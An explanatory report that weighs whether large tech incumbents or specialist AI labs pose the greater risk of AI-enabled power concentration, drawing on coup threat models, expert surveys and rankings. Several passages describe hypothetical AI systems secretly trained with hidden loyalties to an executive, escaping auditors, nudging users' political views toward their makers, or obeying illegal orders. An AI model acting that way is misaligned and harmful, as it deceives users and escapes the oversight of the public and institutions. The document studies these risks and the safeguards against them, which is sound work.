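# Large Tech Companies or Specialist AI Labs: Which Are the Greater Risk for Concentrating Power?

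## The two kinds of company and the risk being compared

The few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are mostly of two kinds. Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were already among the world's largest technology companies before they sold chatbots, with big businesses in advertising, retail or software. OpenAI and Anthropic exist to build AI and sell little else. Researchers who study AI and political power worry that a company of either kind could gain power that governments, courts, rivals and voters can no longer check. Which kind poses the greater risk depends on what each owns, who runs it, and what counts as too much power.

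### From a phone to a chip and back

Suppose that someone types a question into the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, on their phone. The question travels over the mobile network to the edge of Google's network, where Google's systems route it to one computer in a data center. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this computer as trays of AI accelerators, which are chips specialized for the arithmetic of AI, connected to another tray with an ordinary processor and memory. The accelerators run the Gemini model, a large language model, which is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words should come next. The model first processes the whole question, a step that engineers call prefill, and then generates the answer piece by piece. The answer returns to the phone by the same route.

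That trip passes through four layers, or stages in supplying AI. The app is in the product layer, where people use AI. Below it are the model, then the cloud data center, and at the bottom the chips. The two lowest layers together provide compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, count at least five layers because they treat training data and the tools for handling it as a separate layer. Their scheme matches the four-layer one if the data is counted as part of the model layer.

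Once a company has paid for the buildings, the chips and the training of a model, each answer costs very little to produce. Elsworth and colleagues found that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, including a share for machines kept idle in case demand rises. That is less than a television uses in nine seconds. Frost and colleagues describe the same economics across the industry, where each layer takes a large investment up front, the cost per unit can fall as a supplier grows, and a company can save more by working in several layers at once. These economics favor a few very big suppliers, whether or not anyone intends that result.

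If the traveler puts the same question to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the answer comes from an app and a model that Anthropic owns, running on data centers and chips that belong to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud companies. Kahn (2026) reported this in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, citing the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Each of those suppliers is a potential outside check, meaning an independent party whose cooperation a company needs and who could refuse it. Google needs far fewer such parties, but it still needs some. A single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

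### Incumbents, focused labs and full-stack companies

An incumbent is a large technology company with major businesses that predate its AI work. The most relevant American incumbents are Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and the Chinese ones include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chipmaker Nvidia also meets the definition, though its influence comes mostly from supplying chips to other companies. A focused lab is a company whose main business is building frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. The leading examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic.

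A full-stack company owns a substantial business in every layer. Alphabet is the clearest case, with chips of its own design, a cloud service, the Gemini models, and products such as Search and Android. Frost and colleagues place Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta in most or all of their five layers, but they use a looser test that counts a company as present in a layer even if it builds there only for its own use. It is easier to show that these companies have spread across layers than to say exactly which ones are full-stack. Frost and colleagues also examined how listed US companies describe their business in annual reports, leaving out purely internal activity. They found that the AI giants each operated in two of the five layers on average in the early 2000s, and in three to four in recent years. Specialist labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic lead in models but sell little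 compute or cloud service to others, and they are adding capacity mainly through partnerships and investment deals. Some of those deals make the two groups harder to separate, since an incumbent may own part of the lab it supplies. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at roughly $74 billion on paper.

Two businesses are hard to classify. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, does the work of a focused lab, but Alphabet owns it and supplies its money, compute and customers. On questions of power it belongs with the incumbent, because Alphabet's leaders can overrule DeepMind's. Elon Musk founded xAI as a focused lab in 2023 and announced its merger into SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, in February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, put SpaceX's AI revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $7.6 billion,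 more than that of its Starlink satellite internet service, so this incumbent increasingly earns its income from AI.

### What counts as concentrated power, and three routes to it

Power concentration occurs when a small group gains economic, political or military power that others can no longer check. Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to get the outcomes one favors even when others resist. They count power concentration as extreme only if AI helps some actor acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or undo it. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a similar end state in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. The world is a long way from that. According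 to the same profile, no country earns more than a quarter of global GDP and no company earns as much as 1%.

A dominant search engine is a problem for competition law, but it becomes a case of power concentration only once courts, lawmakers and rivals have lost the means to reduce its dominance.

A company could concentrate power through a deliberate seizure, which is an illegitimate attempt by a small group to take control of a state or comparable institutions. In the past this took the cooperation of many people, above all soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. 80,000 Hours argues that a large AI workforce could remove the need for their cooperation. A developer might train models with a hidden loyalty to its own leaders and sell them to the government, and those models might pass the loyalty on to their successors until the armed forces depended on them. A developer far ahead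 in cyberattack capabilities might instead hack military systems directly. 80,000 Hours grants that such scenarios may sound far-fetched and that mature democracies almost never have coups, but it worries that this record comes from a time when coups needed many people to cooperate.

Economic dominance is a slower route to power, and a company can achieve it through lawful sales alone. Stead and Hobbs argue that if governments and industries come to depend on one company's compute or models, that company can dictate terms and resist regulation. 80,000 Hours adds that governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more productively and pay more taxes. It argues that if automation made a few AI companies the source of most public revenue, this reason would weaken even if elections continued.

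A nearer example is the consumer market for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person, such as booking a restaurant or comparing health insurance plans. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, warns that a monopoly or oligopoly in agents could concentrate extraordinary power in a few corporations. It is uncertain whether any such dominance will arise. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, argues that the structure of the market is still open and depends on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. Gahntz uses these two variables to define four scenarios, all of which carry a risk of excessive concentration, though in different layers of the market.

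The remaining route is political influence over the people who make the rules. Companies ordinarily seek it through lobbying and election spending, and the usual result is regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry bends rules or regulators to its own interest. AI may add new tools. 80,000 Hours imagines a company using AI to court each member of Congress individually, offering money and superhuman help in the next campaign. It also raises the possibility that chatbots will give advice that slightly favors the companies that built them, at a time when people rely on that advice to understand politics. 80,000 Hours calls this area the least studied part of the problem and says that nobody yet knows how well such persuasion would work.

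An invented story in the 80,000 Hours profile illustrates how the routes can combine. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all American AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and provides its core software. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger that would create a company with 60% of the compute behind US AI systems, the council's economic models forecast collapse and the proposal is dropped. By 2035 the executives could seize control outright but don't need to. The story isn't evidence that any of this will happen, but it shows why people looking for would-be coup plotters could miss the danger.

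### Willingness, ability and restraint

The risk from a company depends on how likely its leaders are to seek such power or drift into it, how able they would be to get it, and who could stop them. These factors multiply more than they add, so an ambitious executive at a weak company poses little danger, as does a powerful company that courts and suppliers can reliably stop.

An assessment of willingness has to account for the ways companies change without anyone planning it. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that both labs began as a reaction against unrestrained corporate AI, then fell under the same market incentives as the companies they had feared. If they are right, founders' stated intentions are weak evidence of what a company will do ten years later. This applies equally to a large tech company whose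 founders made promises.

Ability depends on models, compute, money and access to users. Restraint can come from inside a company or from outside it. Stead and Hobbs observe that company leaders have always relied on boards and senior executives, and that loyal AI systems could take over much of their work. Internal restraint may therefore weaken at both kinds of company as AI improves. External restraint comes from regulators, courts, competitors, suppliers and customers. Kahn reported that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

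Ability and restraint are hard to separate in practice. A company that buys its own data centers can do more, and it no longer depends on a landlord who might refuse it. How much each factor matters also depends on the route to power. Seizing power requires someone willing to attempt it, while economic dominance hardly requires willingness. One kind of company could therefore be the greater risk on one route and the lesser risk on another.

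### The case for each answer

The case that incumbents are the greater risk starts with their assets. By Stead and Hobbs's figure, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of global AI compute, so many of their rivals must rent from them. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that control of several layers turns market power into "private governance." A provider can use its terms of service to decide what research to permit and whose accounts to suspend, and its technical standards can determine which applications work together. Customers who have built their data and staff skills around one provider cannot easily leave. Marciniak sees the greatest danger where a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get them reviewed, but does not object to size itself. The incumbents'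 position also looks durable. Compute and chip providers come out ahead in all four of Gahntz's scenarios, while the assumptions behind the labs' valuations hold in only one. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could even gain from a crash by absorbing their rivals, unless regulators act first. Incumbents with other income can wait out a bust, and they could concentrate power without their leaders planning to.

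Those who fear the focused labs more give the most weight to models. 80,000 Hours argues that the first developer to automate AI research might start a feedback loop, with each generation of systems speeding up work on the next, and gain a lead that rivals never close. Anthropic expects to reach an early stage of this soon. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes its warning to investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads AI that improves AI as the company's core business plan. If such a lead opened quickly, renting compute might not hold a lab back much, because suppliers would have to recognize the danger before they could refuse, and Anthropic has already signed about $895.4 billion of commitments, nearly all for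 compute and infrastructure. Few people would need to agree on how to use the lead. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the co-founders control will hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule it with the employees' support. Schneier and Sanders say the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic started their labs because they distrusted Google or Meta with this technology, which would give them a reason to keep control of it themselves.

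## What theories of AI-enabled power imply for each kind of company

Researchers who write about AI and political power rarely compare incumbents with focused labs. They describe what a leader would need to escape restraint, so the companies can be compared by whether they have those things or could soon get them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research nonprofit Forethought, is one of the most detailed accounts of deliberate seizure of power. It considers future AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and describes leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a seizure.

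### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought worries first about AI workforces that are loyal to one person, because a leader who had one would no longer need soldiers, officials and employees who might refuse an order. Such a workforce could arise without anyone planning it. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would slow the work down. The system would then obey an instruction to secretly train the next model to favor the chief executive, since that may be legal.

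A focused lab might reach this point sooner, because research and programming make up most of its work and Forethought expects competition to push AI developers to automate. But an incumbent could automate its AI division just as quickly, and that division is the part that matters. In government and the armed forces, the main danger comes from the customer. A president could insist that military AI systems obey even illegal presidential orders, and would gain the power whichever company supplied the systems. One company's refusal would not help much if another company agreed. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a president could gain this power even with many competing suppliers, if the government was already weakening its own checks and the companies failed to refuse together.

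The risk of hidden loyalties, where AI systems are secretly trained to serve one person, is more clearly tied to particular companies. Forethought thinks that if anyone does this, it will most likely be an executive at a leading developer. In 2025, it would have been very hard to do secretly to a prominent model because it took so much technical work. Automated research would remove that obstacle, since AI systems could do the work. Outside auditors might miss a hidden loyalty if their own AI tools were weaker, or if the company withheld its training data. These conditions favor whoever directs the training of frontier models, and a lab's chief executive is close to that work. The head of an incumbent would probably have to go through the executives who run its AI division, any of whom could object, although automation could reduce the number of executives involved. The incumbent's advantage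 is its customers, because a hidden loyalty does the most harm once important institutions use the model. Labs can partly make up for this by selling their models through incumbents' cloud services.

A few people might also get AI far stronger than anyone else's. Forethought expects the number of frontier developers to fall, partly because of cost. It cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. It also compares frontier AI to a natural monopoly, a market such as water supply where costs favor a single supplier. Rising costs help large tech companies, but a sudden gain from automated research would help whichever company got it first. That company could then extend its lead by buying up chips, lobbying for rules that hold back its competitors, or even sabotaging those competitors. Large tech companies have the money to buy chips and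 the lobbyists to seek such rules, while a lab would have to persuade investors or customers to pay. A government might also take over frontier development, in which case officials, rather than executives, would get access to the strongest AI.

Access to the best models can also narrow within a company. Developers already use their models for months before releasing them. A chief executive could demand the strongest system without safety limits or monitoring, citing productivity or legal risk, while employees and customers got weaker versions. This would make hidden loyalties easier to create and harder to find. On Forethought's account, the most worrying company therefore has the best models and a chief executive whom few people can refuse. A rich incumbent without a frontier model does not fit that description, but Alphabet might. As of April 2025, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind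 had ever led the results on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

### Wealth and public understanding

In her account for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes economic forces and epistemic interference alongside deliberate seizure of power. By epistemic interference she means damage to people's ability to understand events and act together in their own interest. Each can strengthen the others. A rich company can buy political influence, and a confused public is less likely to stop it. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that Davidson also takes wealth and public understanding seriously, but that she considers them more important than he does.

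Her economic argument starts with how hard it is to turn money into work. A billionaire with a big project has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to take part and manage them, and organizations get less efficient beyond a certain size. AI workers would remove most of these limits, because a company could add copies by paying for more compute. Companies could then turn money into capability more directly, and use that capability to make more money. That favors the companies that start with the most money and compute, which today are mostly incumbents.

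Hadshar also draws on the "resource curse," the tendency of states that live off oil or diamonds to neglect or exploit their citizens. Norway is an oil-rich but healthy democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, she offered another explanation, that Norway depends less on oil. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of its government revenue, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If that share explains the difference, strong institutions might not protect a democracy that drew nearly all its revenue from AI. Such a government would hesitate to confront its biggest taxpayers. At present those would be incumbent tech companies, since a lab that makes an operating loss, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, has little profit to tax.

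Labs matter more in a scenario that Davidson calls outgrowing the world. One company gets a monopoly on the best AI and grows faster than everyone else for so long that it ends up with more than 99% of all resources. 80,000 Hours considers this speculative. Hadshar thinks it would require a large intelligence explosion, a runaway feedback loop in AI research.

Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours an example of how public understanding could fail. In it, America still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with help from AI systems run by big technology companies. The systems favor candidates who approve of what those companies are doing. Voters no longer have jobs, so they back whoever offers the best handouts, and a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment out of public view. Hadshar's example involves big technology companies, but any company whose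 AI people rely on could have the same influence. She names both Google and OpenAI as organizations with huge and growing stores of data, and ChatGPT gives OpenAI the kind of public reach that incumbents usually have.

Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that people who use ChatGPT already expect it to be biased about OpenAI. Hadshar replied that people also learned to trust much of what they read on the internet. Bias might drive users away only if it is blatant. She worries less about the general public than about journalists and courts, who may need AI to keep up with the flow of information. If she is right, the software that newsrooms and judges use at work matters as much as any consumer chatbot. Hadshar presents all this as a possibility and grants that cheap AI fact-checking could leave people better informed than they are now.

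### A fast lead or a slow spread

These arguments favor different companies largely because they assume different speeds of AI progress. Suppose one developer automates its research three months before another, and automation makes progress ten times faster. By the time the second developer automates its research, the first has made two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The figures are invented, but they show how a small lead could become a large one. If progress then slowed, the second developer would close the gap. 80,000 Hours accepts that an intelligence explosion might slow in this way or never happen.

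If a large lead opened and lasted, being at the frontier when it began would matter most. A focused lab could overtake companies many times its size, despite their shops, search engines and office software. But compute would still matter. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or even billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain, depending on how many chips it could use. If two developers had equally good models, the one with more chips could run more AI researchers. A lab that led at the start could therefore lose to a full-stack company such as Alphabet.

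Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan best state the opposite view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), an essay announcing their new research nonprofit. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will set the pace. In medicine, for example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They do not treat that delay as permanent, and they want to know how regulators could speed up testing. Narayanan and Kapoor published an earlier version of this outlook with the Knight First Amendment Institute. That paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it calls "normal" technologies even though they changed almost everything.

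Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They do not rank companies, but if they are right, power would come from things that are harder to copy than a good model, such as being part of the daily work of hospitals and banks, or having enough money to wait while those customers change their habits. Large tech companies have more of both. Slow adoption would also give courts, lawmakers and rivals more time to respond. Large tech companies could therefore be the greater risk, but with a lower total risk.

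Hadshar is less reassured by slower AI progress. She told 80,000 Hours that some kinds of seizure, such as one in which a company secretly builds a robot army, depend entirely on a big intelligence explosion, but a head of state who demanded personal loyalty from military AI would not need one. Damage to public understanding might matter more if progress is slower, because it takes time to turn control of information into power. She accepts that institutions could cope if change continued at today's speed, but she doesn't expect that speed to last.

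The evidence on speed is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended research, the agents produced papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models. The result suggests that AI can't yet replace researchers, but it is weaker evidence against a feedback loop, which could start while people still chose the research questions if AI did enough of the coding and experiments. Developers' measurements of how much AI speeds up their research are more direct evidence about such a loop than reviews of finished papers.

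Progress could also be fast inside a developer while hospitals, banks and ministries take years to adopt what it invents. Slow adoption would hold back economic dominance, because a company earns little from systems nobody uses. It would do less to stop someone with exclusive access to the strongest AI from seizing power, since that does not depend on wide adoption. A frontier lab would then be the greater risk for a seizure of power, and incumbents the greater risk for lasting dominance.

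### Whether a large workforce restrains its leaders

Incumbents usually employ far more people than labs. 80,000 Hours points out that Amazon takes 1.5 million people to run, and that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. If a large undertaking needs that many people to cooperate, or at least stay silent, a big company should be harder to misuse.

A plot can become much harder to keep secret as more people learn of it. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others, the chance that *n* people all keep quiet is 0.99 to the power of *n*. With 20 people the plot stays secret about 82% of the time, and with 200 people only about 13%. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates.

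However, only employees who know about the plan or have to help with it can resist it, and they can be far fewer than the whole workforce. Amazon's warehouse workers could strike if they learned that executives were misusing a model, but they are in a poor position to find out. Similarly, most Manhattan Project workers did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. It is fairer to compare a lab's research staff with an incumbent's AI division, and by that comparison the incumbent's advantage is much smaller.

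Automation could remove most of the remaining restraint that a large workforce provides. Forethought warns that once AI can develop AI, only senior leaders might still have access to the strongest systems. In the example above, the number of insiders could fall from 200 to 20 while an incumbent's total workforce hardly changed, so anyone judging by headcount would miss the loss of restraint. Size is therefore a modest reason to worry less about incumbents now, and it becomes weaker as AI takes over research.

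Either kind of company could slow this decline. Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages of development, that employees keep their influence even after AI could replace them, and that whistleblowers get legal protection. These measures can reduce productivity, so a company in a close race would be tempted to drop them.

Developers could also choose to automate less. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues criticize the ambition to build autonomous systems that outperform people, because it tends to concentrate power and decision-making in an engineering elite. They prefer AI that adds to human creativity and cooperation. Their criticism applies to any company with that ambition, including Alphabet. But an incumbent that charges per user for office software has at least some reason to want those users to keep their jobs.

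### Whether several rivals are safer than one

Forethought thinks a seizure of power is significantly more likely if only one project develops frontier AI. Nobody else would have the skill to check its models for hidden loyalties, and the armed forces would depend on a single supplier, whose flaws would affect all the AI they used. With several comparable developers, a government could buy from more than one and use each developer's systems to monitor the others'. Competition also gives companies a reason to release their best models, since customers could otherwise go elsewhere. On this argument, specialist labs help reduce the risk, because without OpenAI and Anthropic, American frontier AI would belong to a handful of incumbents.

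A lab is a weaker counterweight to an incumbent that owns part of it and rents it compute, because it is less independent. Forethought recommends "vertical disintegration," though it does not develop the idea at length. This would divide the layers of AI supply among separate companies so that more of them had a say in important decisions. If the idea is sound, a full-stack company poses a greater risk even when it has plenty of competitors, because it can do more without anyone else's agreement.

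Rivals can also work together. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar agreed that executives of evenly matched companies could end up holding too much power as a group. She doubts that other powerful people would reliably notice in time, since ordinary collusion among business elites might look much like a deal to shut them out forever. Some might notice and accept money to go along. Incumbents have more opportunities for such arrangements because they meet in many markets and invest in some of the same labs. Competition also does little to limit political influence when rivals want the same rules.

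80,000 Hours grants that a developer with no competitors would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety, but adds that the race to become that developer could make companies more reckless. The race probably puts more pressure on labs, because a lab that falls behind has no advertising or retail business to support it. Incumbents can slow down because they have other revenue, but that revenue also lets them keep racing after a lab would have run out of money.

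### What theory cannot settle

We cannot yet tell from forecasts whether a fast lead or a slow spread is more likely. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, and the same chance that it could automate all human occupations by 2116. The two achievements sound almost identical, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on wording.

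Theories about opportunities to seize power are also little help in predicting who would take them. Forethought suspects that many potential wrongdoers are opportunists, who would seize power only if they found themselves able to do it easily. If so, it would be more useful to know which company will first have that opportunity than which has the best-intentioned leaders. However, 80,000 Hours notes that people who doubted whether their AI would obey them might not dare to use it to seize power, in case it turned on them.

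There is also no agreed way to weigh a sudden seizure of power against a gradual loss of control to very rich companies. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which process matters most. Someone who thinks a seizure is unlikely but would be catastrophic and permanent will focus first on the frontier developers (the leading labs and Google DeepMind), while someone who thinks economic dominance is much more likely and nearly as bad will focus first on the incumbents. Hadshar advises being very uncertain, because so few people have worked on the subject.

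80,000 Hours points out that closer government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A law that put both AI labs and large tech companies under the control of a small agency might reduce the danger from both and still leave power more concentrated than before, if nobody could overrule the agency.

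## Published rankings and expert surveys

We cannot determine from theory which leaders would use an opportunity to take power, and the best-known rankings provide only indirect evidence. The chief executive of one AI company has ranked the actors who might use AI to seize power. Journalists have scored business tycoons by how powerful they were, researchers have surveyed experts, and several organizations grade AI companies on safety or openness. None of these works ranks companies by how likely they are to misuse advanced AI, but each provides evidence about a narrower question, such as how much wealth a founder controls or how much a company lets outsiders see.

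### Companies compared with states and other groups

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published the essay "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026. In it, he warns that AI will "test who we are as a species," as quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Much of the essay concerns other dangers, such as AI systems that act against human wishes and terrorists who use AI to build weapons. In the part about seizing power, Amodei ranks four types of actor by how much they worry him, considering their access to AI, their existing political power, and any history of repression.

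Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI industries come second. He wants them to use AI for defense, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its forces on its own citizens. Undemocratic countries that host large data centers come third. Most cannot build frontier models, but they could seize the data centers and run AI there for their own ends.

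Amodei ranks AI companies fourth. He points out that they control large data centers, train frontier models and know best how to use them, and that some reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and a company that began building the tools of an autocracy would usually be breaking the law, or at least acting very suspiciously. Amodei still thinks a company could use its products to manipulate its users on a huge scale, and he doubts that ordinary corporate governance can prevent abuses by AI companies. He suggests that companies promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let one person use large amounts of compute without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda.

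Amodei ranks companies below states mainly because companies would find it hard to act without breaking the law or attracting attention. That reason weakens if AI helps a company act secretly, as Forethought fears. The two views differ more about whether anyone would catch companies in time than about what companies want.

The ranking does not separate large tech companies from specialist AI labs, although the reasons given for it apply more fully to Alphabet than to a lab that rents its data centers.

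Amodei also has an interest in the result, and he admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to discuss the danger from AI companies. Ranking China first supports his proposal to stop selling it advanced chips, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Decoder reported that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Contracts like this make it hard to rank states and companies separately, because a company that supplies a government adds to the power of an actor Amodei considers more dangerous. However, an executive who only wanted to protect his company could have left companies off the list. Amodei gives no scores or probabilities, so we cannot tell whether he thinks companies are almost as dangerous as states or far less so.

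Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei worries about a slower process, in which a few people become so rich that they effectively control government policy. He notes that spending on AI data centers already makes up a substantial part of American economic growth. He thinks this ties the financial interests of large tech companies to the political interests of the government, and he sees those companies' reluctance to criticize the government as a sign of this. The concern applies mainly to large tech companies, but it does not affect his ranking, which covers only the seizure and abuse of power by force or manipulation.

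A survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank, compares companies with other groups outside government. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses collected between April 30 and June 16, 2026. Nearly 70% of respondents expected "frontier labs" to gain more political leverage from AI than any other non-state actor. This looks like strong evidence that specialist labs are the greater concern.

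CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, grouped both kinds of company into one option, "Frontier AI labs and large technology firms." Most respondents chose it over armed groups, civil society, criminal networks and a write-in option. The result therefore shows that they expect AI companies of some kind to gain more than those other groups, but not which kind of company they had in mind.

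Of the 362 respondents, 119 answered only the first two sections of the survey, and this question was in the third. At most 243 people can have answered it, so the 70% represents about 170 people or fewer. They were also choosing who would gain the most, which they could do without believing that the winner would gain a dangerous amount.

Respondents to the survey also predicted how many actors would be able to build frontier AI by 2035. Some 46% expected the ability to stay concentrated, 54% expected it to spread, and few took a middle position. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or older. The older group made up 41% of the respondents who gave their age. Without them, the share expecting concentration rises to about 57%, so the overall result depends heavily on who happens to belong to CFR and its partner institutes. While 73% of respondents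 rated themselves as familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, only 39% did so for technical developments in AI.

Even a confident forecast of concentration would not identify which companies would remain. CFR asked respondents how their forecasts would change if a government nationalized a leading lab, but it did not ask about an incumbent buying one.

### Tycoons past and present

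*Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?*, published by The Economist in April 2026, contains the clearest comparison between the leaders of incumbents and labs. It covers 11 waves of technology in America over the past 150 years, from railways to the internet. For each wave, the journalists picked the five people who did most to control, distribute and popularize the technology. They scored each person on personal wealth, on their company's peak revenue, workforce and market value, and on how firmly they controlled the company. They judged control subjectively and adjusted the other figures for the size of the economy or population at the time.

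Henry Ford came first. In 1925 his car company, which his family had wholly owned since 1919, employed about 0.15% of the American population. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, came fourth, the highest of any living person. Elon Musk came eighth and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta eleventh. The Economist attributes Musk's position mostly to cars and rockets, and Zuckerberg's to social media. The three people whose power depends most directly on AI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all finished in the bottom half.

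This is reasonable evidence that the founders of big incumbents are more powerful today than the heads of labs. It is weaker evidence about the future, partly because the ranking treats a larger workforce as a sign of more power. The Economist cites the labs' small workforces as one reason their leaders rank low. A large workforce brought influence in Ford's day, when one employer could shape a whole city, but workers can also restrain their leader. A company that earned Amazon's revenue with a tenth of its staff would score lower on employment, even though its leader would depend on far fewer people.

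The ranking also disadvantages the labs because, as The Economist acknowledges, it compares Ford at his peak with AI leaders who may be many years from theirs. Ten years after its founding, the Ford Motor Company made an annual profit of roughly $1 billion in today's money. OpenAI was not profitable at the same age, though ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users.

Because the ranking scores people, it is also a poor measure of Alphabet's power. Hassabis ranks low partly because he is not the most senior person at Alphabet. The five AI leaders include nobody from Microsoft. That leaves mainly Amazon, Meta and Musk's businesses to compare with OpenAI and Anthropic.

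Small differences in rank, such as the three places between Musk and Zuckerberg, probably mean little. The Economist warns that the data on early tycoons were poor and that some of them disguised their fortunes. Estimates differ by about a third even for the famous fortune of the oil tycoon John D. Rockefeller. The Economist puts its peak at around 1.5% of American GDP, while Amodei's essay puts it at about 2%.

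The ranking measures ability much better than it measures restraint, apart from its rough score for corporate control, so a high score does not show that nobody could check the person who earned it. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Rockefeller's company, Standard Oil, into 34 independent businesses, which The Economist cites as one of several cases in which the American state eventually curbed its tycoons. Rockefeller was enormously powerful, but the courts could act against his company, so his case falls short of power concentration in the strict sense.

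### How severe experts think the danger is

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI, including "power centralization." They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

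For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant outcomes such as more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or the permanent entrenchment of authoritarian rule. Power centralization had an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the three risks that tied for first at 3.49. The experts estimated an 18% chance of catastrophe from power centralization if companies and governments took no further measures (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%), and an 11% chance with practical, cost-effective measures.

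The experts also chose the three risks that worried them most. Power centralization was the second most common choice, at 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. This question is useful because everyone could choose from the whole list, whereas experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about. Just 80 of the 272 claimed expertise in power centralization, and people who study a danger may well have started because they already took it seriously. Saeri and colleagues add that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records.

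The 18% covers more than the chance that someone takes over a country, because the study's definition of power centralization includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and a rise in inequality. A financial loss could also count as a catastrophe even if elections, courts and legislatures kept working normally. Saeri and colleagues accept that their scale may treat very different harms as equal, since permanent authoritarian rule might be far worse than the other outcomes at the same level.

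One expert, for example, feared that incumbents would squeeze new labs through exclusive supply deals, bundled products, intellectual property lawsuits and their control of compute and distribution. Startups such as Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines Lab might then have to close or sell themselves cheaply. The expert classed this harm as "severe" because investors and creditors could lose between $100 million and $10 billion. Such a squeeze would also matter for the concentration of power, since fewer companies would remain at the frontier. But the rating reflects the financial losses, and it would be the same if a startup had failed because its product was bad.
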